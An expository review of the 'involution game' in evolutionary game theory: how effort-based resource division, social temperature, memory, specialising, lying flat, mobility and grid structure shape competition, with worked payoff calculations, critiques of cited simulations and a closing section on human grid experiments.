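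The game takes its name from *neijuan*, the Chinese word for involution, which Asia Society's *Involution* translates as "to spiral inwards". In China today it means competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. In April 2021 a hashtag asking how to explain the word drew hundreds of millions of views within days on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. One popular explanation came from a father in a television drama about parents and schools, who compares education to a cinema where one person stands up to see better. The people behind then have to stand too, and in the end everyone is standing and sees about as well as before.

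People can dislike this kind of competition and still take part. One interviewee in Liang's (2024) *Seeking Stability in China's "Involuted Generation"* hated *neijuan* but added, "I cannot avoid participating in it." University entrance exams and overtime are the standard examples of such competition. If a university admits a fixed proportion of applicants, extra study changes who gets in but not how many do.

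*Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (Li, Ge and Shi, 2026) contrasts involution with the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a pasture, by taking too much from it. In the involution game, players cannot use up the resource and only decide how much effort to put into competing for a share of it. The model assumes that this effort creates nothing. In reality, studying teaches people something and overtime gets some work done, so the game describes only the effort that goes into overtaking others.

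Two papers introduced the game. Wang and Hui (2021) analysed it in a well-mixed population, and *Modeling the social dilemma of involution on a square lattice* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) moved it to a grid.

### Two rules for dividing the resource

Each group of five players shares a resource M. A low-effort player spends c, a high-effort player spends d, which is larger than c, and each player earns

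payoff = share × M − own effort.

On the four-neighbour grid, a player belongs to five overlapping groups, as in the public goods game, and spends its effort in each. The shares depend on effort instead of being equal, and the literature uses two rules to set them.

Huang and Wang (2023), in *Memory-based involution dilemma on square lattices*, follow the 2022 grid paper and use an exponential rule:

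share = exp(own effort/κ)/(sum of exp(effort/κ) over the group)

The parameter κ is the social temperature. When κ is close to 0, the players who make the most effort take the whole resource. When κ is very large, everyone gets nearly a fifth of it.

According to Li and colleagues, the 2022 paper bases this rule on the principle of maximum entropy, which comes from statistical physics. Suppose we know only how strongly a society rewards effort, expressed as the average effort E of whoever receives a unit of the resource. Many divisions fit that average. The principle selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the most even division that still fits. If pᵢ is the share of player i and eᵢ its effort, one maximises

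−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢeᵢ = E.

Adding the two conditions with multipliers μ and λ and setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives −ln pᵢ − 1 + μ + λeᵢ = 0. Each share is therefore proportional to exp(λeᵢ), with κ = 1/λ. This derives the form of the rule but not the value of κ, and it is not evidence that employers or universities divide resources this way.

The social temperature κ, which governs how players divide the resource, is easy to confuse with the copying noise K, which governs how they copy each other. The notation also varies between papers. Huang and Wang write κ₁ for the social temperature and κ₂ for the copying noise. Wang and Szolnoki (2022), in *Involution game with spatio-temporal heterogeneity of social resources*, write κ for the copying noise and have no social temperature.

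Wang and Szolnoki divide the resource in proportion to effective effort, a rule they take from Wang and Hui. A low-effort player's effective effort is c and a high-effort player's is βd. At β = 1, shares are proportional to actual effort. If β is below 1, extra effort is less efficient, like the last hours of a long working day. If βd is below c, the high-effort player gets a smaller share than the low-effort one.

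Under the exponential rule, only differences in effort matter, so adding ten hours to everyone's week changes no shares. Under the proportional rule, only ratios matter, so doubling everyone's hours changes no shares. For two effort levels, one number is enough to describe either rule. Let a be how many times as much a high-effort player gets as a low-effort player in the same group. Then

a = exp((d − c)/κ) under the exponential rule, and a = βd/c under the proportional rule.

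### One group at M = 54

Suppose c = 1, d = 15 and M = 54. If all five players make a low effort, each gets 10.8 and keeps 9.8. If all five make a high effort, each still gets 10.8 but has a net loss of 4.2.

At κ = 1, a is about 1.2 million, and a single high-effort player among four low-effort ones takes almost the whole resource and nets 39. At κ = 10, a is about 4.06, so the high-effort player gets 4.06/8.06 of the resource, or about half, and nets 12.2. At κ = 100, it gets 22%, which is worth 12.1, less than its effort of 15.

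The table shows what a player earns with each strategy, depending on how many of the other four make a high effort.

| Others making a high effort | κ = 1, low effort | κ = 1, high effort | κ = 10, low effort | κ = 10, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 39.0 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 2.8 | −2.3 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −4.2 | 2.1 | −4.2 |

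At κ = 1, a high effort earns more than a low one if at most two of the other players make a high effort. At κ = 10, it earns more only if none of them does. In both cases a player does best by making a high effort when few others do and a low effort when many do, as in a snowdrift game.

Each switch from low to high effort lowers the group's total payoff by 14. The temperature determines who bears this loss but doesn't change its size. The total is 54 minus everyone's effort, which makes 49 with five low-effort players, 35 if one of them switches to high effort, and −21 with five high-effort players.

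### When each strategy can enter a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population, the calculation needs only the two extreme cases. If everyone makes a low effort, each player earns M/5 − c. A rare high-effort player finds four low-effort partners and earns aM/(a + 4) − d. High effort can therefore enter if

M > 5(d − c)(a + 4)/(4(a − 1)).

If everyone makes a high effort, each player earns M/5 − d, and a rare low-effort player earns M/(4a + 1) − c. Low effort is shut out if

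M > 5(d − c)(4a + 1)/(4(a − 1)).

Both formulas assume that a is above 1. Otherwise, a high effort costs more without bringing a larger share, so nobody gains from it. Wang and Szolnoki derive the same two conditions for groups of any size by checking when each uniform population is stable in the equation of motion under the Fermi rule. Neither condition depends on the copying noise K.

For c = 1 and d = 15, the thresholds are:

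| Rule | a | High effort enters above | Low effort is shut out above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, κ = 1 | 1.2 million | M = 17.5 | M = 70 |
| Exponential, κ = 5 | 16.4 | M = 23.2 | M = 75.7 |
| Exponential, κ = 10 | 4.06 | M = 46.1 | M = 98.6 |
| Exponential, κ = 100 | 1.15 | M = 600 | M = 652 |
| Proportional, β = 1 | 15 | M = 23.75 | M = 76.25 |
| Proportional, β = 0.2 | 3 | M = 61.25 | M = 113.75 |

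The two thresholds are 52.5 apart in every row. The difference between their formulas is 15(d − c)/4, which doesn't depend on a. A higher social temperature or a lower β therefore moves the range of mixed populations to higher M without changing its width. For groups of n players the width is n(n − 2)(d − c)/(n − 1). This is zero for n = 2, so when only two players compete, high effort takes over as soon as it can enter, and there is no snowdrift-like range.

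Between the thresholds, each strategy can enter a population of the other, so the two coexist. Wang and Szolnoki note that this mixed state is hard to study directly and compute it numerically. Groups of five have only one such state, because the advantage of high effort falls with each additional high-effort player in the group. In the table for κ = 1, the advantage falls from 29.2 to 13, 4, −0.5 and −3.2. The average advantage over random groups therefore falls steadily as high effort spreads, and it reaches zero exactly once. At M = 54, it reaches zero when 77% of players make a high effort at κ = 1, and when 19% do at κ = 10.

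As M increases, the involution game thus resembles three of the four basic games in turn. It resembles the harmony game below the lower threshold, the snowdrift game between the thresholds and the prisoner's dilemma above the upper one.

More resources can therefore make everybody poorer. At κ = 1 and M = 17, all players make a low effort and earn 2.4 per group. At M = 54, players of both kinds earn about −1, because they responded to the extra resource with an even larger increase in effort. At M = 70, when low effort disappears, they still earn −1. Their earnings return to 2.4 only at M = 87, about five times the original resource.

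### Why a costlier effort can attract more players

At β = 1.2, high effort becomes rarer as its cost d rises, both in the formulas and in Wang and Szolnoki's grid simulations. At low β or high κ, the share of high-effort players can first rise with d and then fall.

Under the proportional rule with β = 0.8 and c = 1, a high effort must exceed 1.25 before it brings a larger share than a low effort. At M = 50, the well-mixed thresholds give the following sequence:

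| High effort d | Population |
|---|---|
| up to about 1.3 | all low effort |
| 1.3 to 9.4 | all high effort |
| 9.4 to 34.7 | both |
| above 34.7 | all low effort |

Wang and Szolnoki saw the same order on the grid. High effort did not spread at small d, took over once d was large enough to make it worthwhile, and lost again when its cost became too high. With a moderate resource, low effort won at every d. The formula is also consistent with this, since high effort can never enter a well-mixed population if M is below 11.25 at β = 0.8, or below about 28.3 at β = 0.4.

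Under the exponential rule, the rise happens for a different reason. Suppose M = 54 and κ = 10, and one player makes slightly more effort than the other four. Each extra unit of effort raises its share by 4/(25κ), which is worth 0.16 × 54/10, or 0.86, but costs 1, so a little more effort doesn't pay. A much larger effort can pay, because the weight in the rule grows exponentially with effort. With these values, high effort can enter only if d is between about 6.3 and 40. Beyond 40 it fails because no player can win more than the whole resource.

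This happens for M between about 4.46κ and 6.25κ. If M is higher, even a small extra effort is worthwhile, and high effort is most common when the extra effort is small. At κ = 1, the range is only 4.5 to 6.25, so the effect is easy to miss at low temperatures.

### The grid simulations

The grid studies all use the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 and the four-neighbour grid with groups of five, and start with equal numbers of low-effort and high-effort players. Other details differ:

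| Study | Division rule | Grid | Payoff | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Wang | exponential | 100 by 100 | sum over five groups | 1,000 steps |
| Wang and Szolnoki | proportional, with β | 400 by 400 | average over five groups | 10,000 steps |
| Zhu and colleagues | proportional, with β | 200 by 200 | sum over five groups | usually 10,000 to 1,000,000 steps |

The last of these, *Evolution of cooperation and competition in multilayer networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), links the involution game to a public goods game but also reports results without the link. Wang and Szolnoki average payoffs instead of summing them, so K = 0.1 in their model is equivalent to K = 0.5 in the other two.

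According to Li and colleagues, the 2022 grid paper found that involution intensifies when resources are more abundant, weakens when allocation is more random (a higher social temperature), and varies non-monotonically with the cost of a high effort. Huang and Wang checked these results with and without memory and found the same pattern.

At κ = 1 and d = 15, nearly all players in Huang and Wang's simulations chose low effort when M was small. High-effort players appeared above a critical M, and their share then grew until they filled the grid. When κ rose from 1 to 5 and then to 10, the region of the M–d map in which high effort was common shrank each time.

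In the simulations, high effort appeared at about the same critical M for κ = 1 and κ = 5, whereas the well-mixed formula gives an increase from 17.5 to 23.2. This increase is small compared with the rise to 46.1 at κ = 10, which is probably why it does not stand out in the simulations.

These results agree in direction with the well-mixed calculation. As M rises, the population moves from all low effort through a mixture to all high effort, and κ, β and d act as the formulas predict. Wang and Szolnoki also conclude that their uniform grid and the well-mixed population generally behave alike. But the grid changes the proportions in the mixture and the values at which one strategy disappears.

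At M = 54, κ = 1 and d = 15, Huang and Wang's grid soon settled with about half the players making a high effort, compared with 77% in a well-mixed population. Average effort is then 8 instead of 11.8, so the average player earns 2.8 per group instead of losing about 1. This is probably because copying produces small clusters. Low-effort players in a group with no high-effort player earn 9.8 each, while high-effort players who share a group waste effort competing with each other.

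### Why low effort dies out earlier on the grid

Clusters don't help low-effort players once they are rare. With c = 1, d = 6 and shares proportional to effort, the formula gives M = 31.25 as the value above which they disappear from a well-mixed population. In the lattice simulations by Zhu and colleagues, they disappeared at about 26.6.

At M = 30, a single low-effort player in a grid of high-effort players gets 1/25 of the resource in each of its five groups and earns 5 × 1.2 − 5 = 1. High-effort players far away get a fifth in each group and earn 30 − 30 = 0. In a well-mixed population, where players compare themselves with someone from another group, low effort would therefore spread.

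On the grid, the low-effort player compares itself only with its neighbours, each of which shares two of its groups. In those two groups, a neighbour gets 6/25 of the resource instead of 1/5, because the low-effort player has held back. The neighbour earns 2 × 7.2 + 3 × 6 − 30 = 2.4 in total, which is more than the low-effort player earns, so the low-effort player soon copies it.

A single low-effort player earns more than its neighbours only if M is below 10/11 of the well-mixed threshold. This fraction is the same for any c and d and under both division rules. In the example, the limit is 28.4.

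Growing beyond a pair is harder, because two adjacent low-effort players hold back in some of the same groups, which benefits the high-effort players around them even more. At M = 27, each of the pair earns 0.9, while the high-effort players earn 0.8 at the ends of the pair and 1.9 along its sides. The pair can therefore grow at its ends but not at its sides, like the thin branches of cooperators in the snowdrift game. It can grow at its ends only if M is below 27.2, and at its sides only if M is below 26.0. The simulated threshold of 26.6 lies between these values.

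The same calculation works for the exponential rule. Huang and Wang fixed κ = 1 and M = 76 and raised d until low-effort players could survive, at around d = 20.

| Case | Well-mixed population | One low-effort player out-earns its neighbours | An adjacent pair can grow | Grid simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, β = 1, d = 6 | M < 31.25 | M < 28.4 | M < 27.2 at the ends, 26.0 at the sides | M < 26.6 |
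| Exponential rule, κ = 1, M = 76 | d > 16.2 | d > 17.7 | d > 19.0 at the ends, 19.7 at the sides | d > about 20 |

In both cases the grid makes it harder for low effort to survive, and the pair explains most of the difference. The counts ignore noise and larger clusters, so the close match may be partly coincidence.

The other end of the range, where high effort is rare, changes less. At κ = 1 and d = 15, a lone high-effort player out-earns its neighbours if M is above 15.9, slightly below the well-mixed threshold of 17.5. But once a neighbour has copied it, the two share the resource in two groups, and they out-earn the surrounding low-effort players only if M is above 19.4. Between these values, if players update one at a time, the high-effort player keeps becoming a pair and then a single player again. It wanders across the grid without multiplying, as small gangs of defectors do in the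 noisy prisoner's dilemma.

### When the two efforts are nearly equal, the grid protects low effort

The result is different if d is only slightly larger than c. The involution game then becomes a public goods game, in which players contribute by holding back.

Under the exponential rule, suppose that the difference d − c is small compared with κ. A player who makes a low effort instead of a high one leaves each of the other four members of its group M(d − c)/(25κ) more. Within the group, the high-effort players are ahead by M(d − c)/(5κ) − (d − c). In a public goods game, a contribution of 1 brings each other member r/5, and defectors are ahead by 1. The ratio of these two quantities is the same in both games if

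r = M/(M − 5κ).

The well-mixed threshold of r = 5 corresponds to M = 6.25κ, which both entry thresholds also approach as d approaches c. At K = 0.5, the grid thresholds of r = 3.74 and r = 5.49 mean that low effort survives when M is below about 6.8κ and takes over when M is below about 6.1κ. These limits vary somewhat with the noise, which matters more when the two efforts are closer together.

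The grid therefore lets low effort survive at values of M where everyone in a well-mixed population would make a high effort. This affects how the share of high effort changes with d. At κ = 10 and M = 70, high effort takes over a well-mixed population if d is slightly above c, and its share only falls as d rises further. Huang and Wang found that on the grid the share of high effort first rose with d and then fell when M was around 70 for κ = 10 and around 35 for κ = 5. The conversion gives similar values of M as the limit for low effort, 68 and 34.

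Whether the grid helps or harms low effort depends on how much extra effort the high-effort players make. If the extra effort is small, each high-effort player takes a little from every member of its groups, and low-effort players gain by clustering, as cooperators do in the public goods game. If it is large, the first few high-effort players take nearly everything and have little to gain from each other, as in the snowdrift game. Scattered low-effort players then do best in a well-mixed population, where the players who profit from their low effort are not the ones they copy.

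## Changing the competition: uneven resources, memory, specialising, opting out and moving

In the basic involution game, every group competes for the same resource, players compare only their latest payoffs, and nobody can leave. Several studies each change one of these assumptions. Most of the changes appear in only one paper each, with one rule for dividing the resource and one level of copying noise, so simple payoff counts are often the only way to check how general a result is.

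### Uneven resources

Wang and Szolnoki gave each cell of their 400 by 400 grid its own resource, drawn at random between M₀ − η and M₀ + η. The average stays at M₀, and η sets how much the cells differ. Each of a player's five groups therefore competes for a different resource.

Comparing such a grid with a uniform one at M₀ would be misleading, because the share of high-effort players doesn't rise linearly with M. Suppose a high effort costs 15, a low one costs 1, and β is 1.2. In a well-mixed population, high effort can enter only if M is above 22.6, so a uniform population at M = 20 has no high-effort players. If resources range from −10 to 50, however, some groups are above the threshold, and one would expect some high effort even if the groups didn't affect each other.

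To separate this averaging from a spatial effect, Wang and Szolnoki simulated uniform grids at every whole-number M. They averaged the high-effort shares from M₀ − η to M₀ + η and subtracted this average from the share on the uneven grid. The remaining difference comes from the overlap between groups.

At β = 1.2 and M₀ = 50, high effort was less common on the uneven grid than in the estimate over much of the range of η and effort costs. At M₀ = 0 it was more common than in the estimate, though still rare. Wang and Szolnoki conclude that uneven resources reduce involution where resources are rich and increase it where they are modest. They attribute the reduction to network reciprocity, in which low-effort players do better when they have each other as neighbours. The evidence for the increase is weak, because with average resources of 0 about half the groups are dividing a loss.

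Their most surprising result is for β = 0.8 and M₀ = 50. At this β, high effort brings the smaller share if its cost d is below 1.25. High effort died out on uniform grids at every M from 20 to 80, but survived on uneven grids whose resources all lay within that range.

Location is a likely reason. At d = 1.2 and M = 50, a high-effort player among four low-effort ones earns 0.6 less per group than they do. But at η = 30, location alone creates a gap between two neighbours' average payoffs with a standard deviation of 1.7, so a high-effort player in a rich spot can earn more than its low-effort neighbours and be copied by them. A player who is richer than all its neighbours rarely changes strategy, so part of the random starting mixture survives around such places. This would raise the share of high effort where it is rare and lower it where it is common, without any benefit from clusters.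 Location can matter only where the two efforts are similar, since at d = 15 the payoff gap between strategies is often much larger than the gap between places.

Wang and Szolnoki also let each cell draw a new resource with a given probability at every step, keeping η at 30. Consistent with this account, even fairly low probabilities brought the results back to those of the uniform grid, because no place stayed rich for long.

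At β = 0.4, where high effort is very inefficient, the pattern partly reverses. When d is below 2.5, uneven resources reduce high effort mainly where the average resource is small.

Wang and Szolnoki also calculated the well-mixed case, in which players copy only others with the same resource. Everyone makes a low effort only if even the richest groups are below the lower threshold, and everyone makes a high effort only if even the poorest are above the upper one. Unevenness therefore extends the range of M₀ that gives a mixed population by η at each end. For d = 15 and β = 1.2, setting η = 30 raises the upper limit from 75 to 105 and lowers the lower limit below 0.

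### Memory

Huang and Wang let players compare their average payoffs over the current round and the previous T rounds, because past results can continue to matter. University entrance scores can stay valid for years, for example, and an employee who works overtime gradually builds up standing. They kept the exponential rule, and all players updated at once.

The effect of memory depends on the resource M and the social temperature κ. At d = 15, the share of high-effort players changed with longer memory as follows:

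| Social temperature | Falls | First rises, then falls | Rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | M = 30 | M = 48 | M = 54 |
| κ = 5 | M = 40 | M = 58 | M = 60 |
| κ = 10 | M = 80, and at every other M tested | | |

The opening rounds partly explain this. Every run starts with half the players making a high effort, and memory keeps the payoffs of those rounds on record for longer. At κ = 1 and M = 30, a high-effort player in such a random mixture loses 3.4 per group on average, and a low-effort player loses 0.6. At M = 54, the high-effort player earns 5.9 and the low-effort player loses 0.3. The two do equally well at M = 37 for κ = 1 and at M = 44 for κ = 5. Memory reduced high effort when M was below these values and, at least up to a certain memory length, increased it when M was above them.

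This doesn't work at κ = 10, where high effort starts with an advantage above M = 69 but memory still reduced it at M = 80. Runs that start with 10% or 90% high-effort players would show how much the first rounds matter.

A long memory also makes it harder for players to learn from each other which strategy works, because a player keeps its past payoffs when it switches strategy. Suppose a low-effort player loses 5 per round for 100 rounds, then switches to high effort and earns 15 in the next round. With T = 100, its average payoff is still −4.8, so its neighbours see a high-effort player with a poor record, although only high effort earned a positive payoff.

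At κ = 10, the benefit of memory levels off, with little difference between remembering 50 and 100 rounds. Memory can also change how the share of high effort responds to its cost. At κ = 10 and M = 76, with a memory of five rounds or fewer, everyone made a high effort when d was small, and the share fell as d rose. With a memory of ten rounds or more, the share rose to a peak near d = 11 and then fell.

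### Specialising

Competitors can also choose where to spend their effort. *Involution game with strategy of specialization* (Li, 2023) splits the resource M into two equal halves. An ordinary player spends E/2 on each half, while a specialist spends the whole effort E on one half, chosen by a coin toss. Both spend the same total effort, so their payoffs differ only in how much of the resource they win.

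The exponential rule divides each half of the resource separately. A specialist has weight exp(E/κ) in one half and 1 in the other, while an ordinary player has weight exp(E/2κ) in both. The specialist's two weights add up to more than the ordinary player's, by (exp(E/2κ) − 1)². If E equals κ, a single specialist among four ordinary players gets 21.2% of the whole resource, compared with 20% under an even split.

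Li simulated 2,500 players on a 50 by 50 grid, with the Fermi rule and simultaneous updating. Specialists almost always took over unless E was very small compared with κ. In that range, either strategy could win. (Li's conclusion states the ratio the other way round, but the simulations and the formula agree that specialists win when E/κ is large.)

Li calls the sharp change near E/κ = 0 a phase transition, but the payoff formula has no threshold there, since specialists have the higher payoff at every positive E. When that advantage is tiny, copying is close to random, and on a small grid chance can decide which strategy takes over. On a larger grid, a smaller advantage should be enough for specialists to take over, so the apparent transition would move closer to 0.

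The social temperature matters more when the two strategies have different costs. At E = 0.1, specialists generally won at κ = 0.1, where small differences in effort decide who gets the resource. At κ of 20 or more, the shares are nearly equal and the lower-cost strategy usually won. At κ = 10, a lower-cost ordinary strategy won when the resource was small, and specialists won over much of the remaining range.

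Li suggests that the model can explain why the division of labour becomes finer. But specialists in the model don't become better at anything. They gain only because the exponential rule rewards concentrated effort, and dividing each half in proportion to effort makes them do worse than ordinary players. With E = 1, four ordinary players spend a total of 2 on each half. A specialist who joins them gets a third of one half, or 1/6 of the resource, while a fifth ordinary player would get 1/5. Under the proportional rule, each extra unit of effort on the same half brings less than the last, so spreading effort out is better.

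### Lying flat and prizes by rank

Chinese slang also has a term for refusing to compete and doing the minimum, *tang ping* ("lying flat"). He, Qian and colleagues (2024) added it as a third strategy alongside cooperation and involution in *Involution-Cooperation-Lying Flat Game on a Network-Structured Population in the Group Competition*.

In a calculation for a well-mixed population, using the exponential rule with κ = 1, M = 54, and efforts of 1 and 15, 77% of players make the high effort when they cannot opt out, and both kinds of player lose about 1 per group. A player who makes no effort wins almost nothing but has no cost, so it does better than both.

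Lying flat then spreads until the low-effort players have disappeared and 72% of players make a high effort. Average effort falls only from 11.8 to 10.7, because most of the people who lie flat used to make an ordinary effort. High-effort players and those who lie flat both roughly break even. Lying flat doesn't take over, because a single high-effort player wins the whole resource in a group where nobody else makes an effort.

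Under the proportional rule with β = 1, a player who makes no effort gets no share and earns 0. At M = 54, low-effort players in the mixed population still earn about 0.5, so lying flat cannot enter the population. Whether players opt out in the model therefore depends on whether a player who makes no effort still gets a share.

Many real prizes go by rank. A university with a fixed number of places admits the best applicants, however small the gap between the last one in and the first one out. Wang and Szolnoki, Huang and Wang and Li all divide the resource by the amount of effort instead. Suppose each group of five has a fixed number of equal prizes, worth M in total. High-effort players come first, and a lottery settles ties. With efforts of 1 and 15, the two entry conditions for a well-mixed population are:

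| Prizes for five players | High effort can enter above | Low effort is shut out above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M = 17.5 | M = 70 |
| 2 | M = 46.7 | M = 70 |
| 3 | M = 105 | M = 70 |
| 4 | M = 280 | M = 70 |

One prize gives the same thresholds as the exponential rule at κ = 1. Three or four prizes reverse the order of the thresholds. With three prizes and M between 70 and 105, a population is stable if everyone makes a low effort or if everyone makes a high effort, as in the stag hunt.

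This happens because the first person to work harder gains less than the first person to relax would lose. Among low-effort players, switching to high effort raises a player's chance of a prize from 60% to 100%, while among high-effort players, switching to low effort cuts it from 60% to 0. Plentiful prizes make it harder for high effort to get started, but they give no one a reason to reduce effort once everyone is working hard. Sharing by effort never produces this situation in groups of five, because the range between the thresholds always allows both strategies.

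### Fighting as a third option

de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest dynamics between cooperation and exploitation*, start from the prisoner's dilemma with S = 0. They add fighters, who contest a neighbour's wealth directly instead of cooperating or defecting. Any meeting that involves a fighter becomes a contest, even if the other player doesn't want one. Each side stakes part of its wealth, and the winner takes the loser's stake.

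The chance of winning follows a formula that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced to study competition for political favours. If the two stakes are r₁ and r₂, the first player wins with probability

r₁^γ/(r₁^γ + r₂^γ).

At γ = 1 the contest is fair, since a player who stakes three times as much wins three times as often. If γ is below 1, the contest favours the poorer player. For example, with γ = 0.45 and stakes of 3 and 1, the richer player wins with probability 0.62, so on average it loses 0.52 and the poorer player gains the same amount.

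Players accumulate earnings but lose a tenth of their wealth each round, so the wealth of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators approaches 36. The simulations used a 100 by 100 grid with four neighbours per player, the Fermi rule at K = 0.1 and simultaneous updating. They started with a third of the players following each strategy, ran for about 10,000 rounds and were repeated 100 times.

At γ = 0.45, fighters survived only if players staked more than about 40% of their wealth. At b = 1.1, the share of fighters peaked above 40% at a stake of about 80%, then fell because larger stakes also mean larger losses. Cooperators and fighters coexisted without defectors up to about b = 1.8, at a stake of about 70%. Fighters died out at every stake once γ was above about 0.6.

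Fighters create no wealth, and they can only take it from cooperators when contests favour the poor. If cooperators disappear, the remaining wealth shrinks towards zero, which de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues call a dead economy.

Most of the range of b in which cooperation survives doesn't depend on fighters, although they present fighters as extending it. When stakes were too small for fighters to last, cooperation still survived until b was about 1.75. This is far beyond the limit of 1.078 for four neighbours when players compare only the payoffs of one round. The obvious difference is accumulated wealth, which acts as a memory of about ten rounds. The clearer effect of fighters is to remove defectors at values of b where cooperators and defectors would otherwise coexist. Fighters and cooperators also need moderate losses of wealth to coexist. They stopped coexisting when players kept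 all their wealth and when they lost all of it each round.

### Replacing players who fall below a survival level

In most of the models so far, players with low payoffs may change strategy, but they don't die. Wang and Wang (2015), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatial Network with Limited Resource*, give each player a fixed probability of cooperating, between 0 and 1. Players on a 100 by 100 grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. The environment then supplies a fixed amount of resource, which the players share in proportion to their payoffs. Each player consumes 1 unit, and anyone who gets less dies. A neighbour's offspring takes the empty cell, with richer neighbours more likely to be the parent.

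The supply per player determines how harsh the competition is. At 1.01, a player dies if its payoff is more than about 1% below average, while at 1.9 it can survive with just over half the average.

At b = 1.1 and a supply of 1.01, the average probability of cooperating rose to nearly 1. Wang and Wang explain that players who cooperate next to defectors die first, while those in groups of cooperators survive. The defectors then run out of cooperators to exploit, their payoffs fall, and offspring of cooperators take their cells. At a supply of 1.9, the average stayed near 0.5, the value expected from the random start, because few players die and selection has little effect.

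In Wang and Wang's results, scarcity promotes cooperation most only when the temptation b is small, although they state the conclusion generally. For large b, cooperation was highest at an intermediate supply of about 1.2. When the supply is very tight, exploited cooperators die faster than their clusters can form.

As in the involution game, the total supply here doesn't depend on what players do. Zhu and colleagues instead let a public goods game on one layer generate the resources that players compete for on another. They found that this feedback can raise or lower cooperation, depending on the conditions before the games were linked.

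### Moving

When Li and colleagues let players move, they placed 2,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid, leaving four fifths of it empty. Players spent an effort of 0.1 or 0.2 in each contest and divided each cell's resource in proportion to effort. The resource was richer in one half of the grid. A player's position determined whom it competed with, but at each update it picked a partner from anywhere on the grid and used the Fermi rule with K = 1 to decide whether to copy it. The player could then move to an empty cell beside that partner, with a probability that also rose with the partner's payoff advantage.

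The paper is inconsistent about the effect of movement. Two passages describe movement as suppressing high effort, but another associates it with high involution. The reported numbers, averages over 50 runs of 3,000 steps, support the association with high involution.

| Resource per cell, both halves added | High-effort share without movement | High-effort share with movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | low if the halves are fairly similar, near 1 if one is more than 15 times richer |
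| 3 | 0 | 0.8 to 0.9 if the halves are similar, otherwise near 1 |
| 5 | near 1 | near 1 |

Movement therefore raised the share of high effort or left it unchanged. The details for a total of 2 are uncertain because two passages conflict. In one, the high-effort share is below 0.2 when one half is two to five times richer than the other, while in the other passage, for the same settings, it is above 0.5 when the ratio exceeds two.

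Crowding is the likely cause. On a grid that is one-fifth full, a player has no rival in 41% of its contests, and extra effort in those contests is wasted. Players who can move gather where the resource is. With a total resource of 3 and one half of the grid twice as rich as the other, 96% of players ended up in the richer half when movement was most frequent. This nearly doubled the density there, so players had more rivals as well as more to compete for. Higher density alone also increased effort. With equal halves and free movement, 75% of players made a high effort when there were 2,000 of them, and 99% did when there were 3,000.

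The rate of movement hardly affected the final share of high effort. At the lowest non-zero rate reported, 5%, a player moves in roughly 2% of its updates, or about 60 times in a run. That is enough for the player to reach the rich half, so a higher rate mostly gets it there sooner. Much rarer or costly movement could give a different result, and Li and colleagues list the lack of a movement cost as a limitation.

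The case without movement is harder to explain. Li and colleagues support their simulations with an approximate theory, which predicts that high effort takes over when the average resource per cell is above 0.63. With a total of 3 the average is 1.5, yet high effort appeared in the simulations only when players could move. The theory uses the average number of rivals, 0.8, in place of the varying number. Counting each possible number separately raises the threshold to about 1.0, which is consistent with the absence of high effort at a total of 2 but not at 3. The comparison between moving and staying depends on this case, so someone needs to repeat the simulations without movement before relying on the size of the effect.

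The layout of the resource also mattered. When Li and colleagues replaced the two halves with twenty alternating stripes, the share of high effort at a resource ratio of 0.8 fell from nearly 1 to 0.87, and players spread out more evenly. On Wang and Szolnoki's full grid, where nobody moves, unevenness could reduce high effort even where resources were rich. But if players can move to follow the resource, large differences between regions concentrate the competition.

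Li and colleagues compare their players to food delivery riders and to shops selling similar goods, but they use no data on either. Li's restaurants on delivery platforms, Huang and Wang's exam scores, and Wang and Szolnoki's workers in richer and poorer countries are also illustrations. Testing the models would require measuring how pay or admission responds to effort, for example from hours worked and bonuses within one company. These measurements could distinguish the exponential rule from the proportional one, and the rule determines whether specialising is advantageous and whether lying flat can spread.

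## Experiments with people on a grid

In the models so far, players revise their strategies by a rule that the modeller chose. Experimenters have put people on virtual grids to find out which rule they actually follow, and whether fixed neighbours make them cooperate more. Volunteers sit at separate computers and don't know who their neighbours are. In each round they choose one action for all their neighbours, then see what each neighbour chose and earned. In the control condition, the computer shuffles everyone's position before every round, so players have the same number of neighbours but cannot form lasting clusters.

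### Do people copy their best neighbour?

For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 by 4 torus, where everyone had four neighbours. Two neighbours who cooperated earned 30 cents each, and two who defected earned 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. On the usual scale, these payoffs correspond to b = 1.5 and S = −0.5. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while the computer shuffled neighbours in the other ten.

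Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with shuffled ones. It fell in both conditions, with no significant difference between them.

To test for copying, Traulsen and colleagues checked how often players took the strategy of the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours. At first, 62% of the decisions fitted this rule, and the share that didn't fit shrank by about 4% per round. But there are only two strategies, so a player who chooses at random fits the rule half of the time. If the 38% that didn't fit were random choices, about as many random choices fitted the rule by chance, which leaves 24% for copying in the opening rounds. By the last round, the same calculation gives about 30% random choices and 70% copying. Simulated groups that mixed copying and random choice in these proportions reproduced the decline in cooperation, and keeping neighbours fixed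 made almost no difference in the simulations.

Players sometimes switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours had just used, which no copying rule allows. Among cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated, 28% defected in the next round, and among defectors whose neighbours all defected, 25% cooperated. Clusters of cooperators hardly ever formed. Only 45 of the 5,760 decisions came from a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours, while 1,400 came from a defector with four defecting neighbours.

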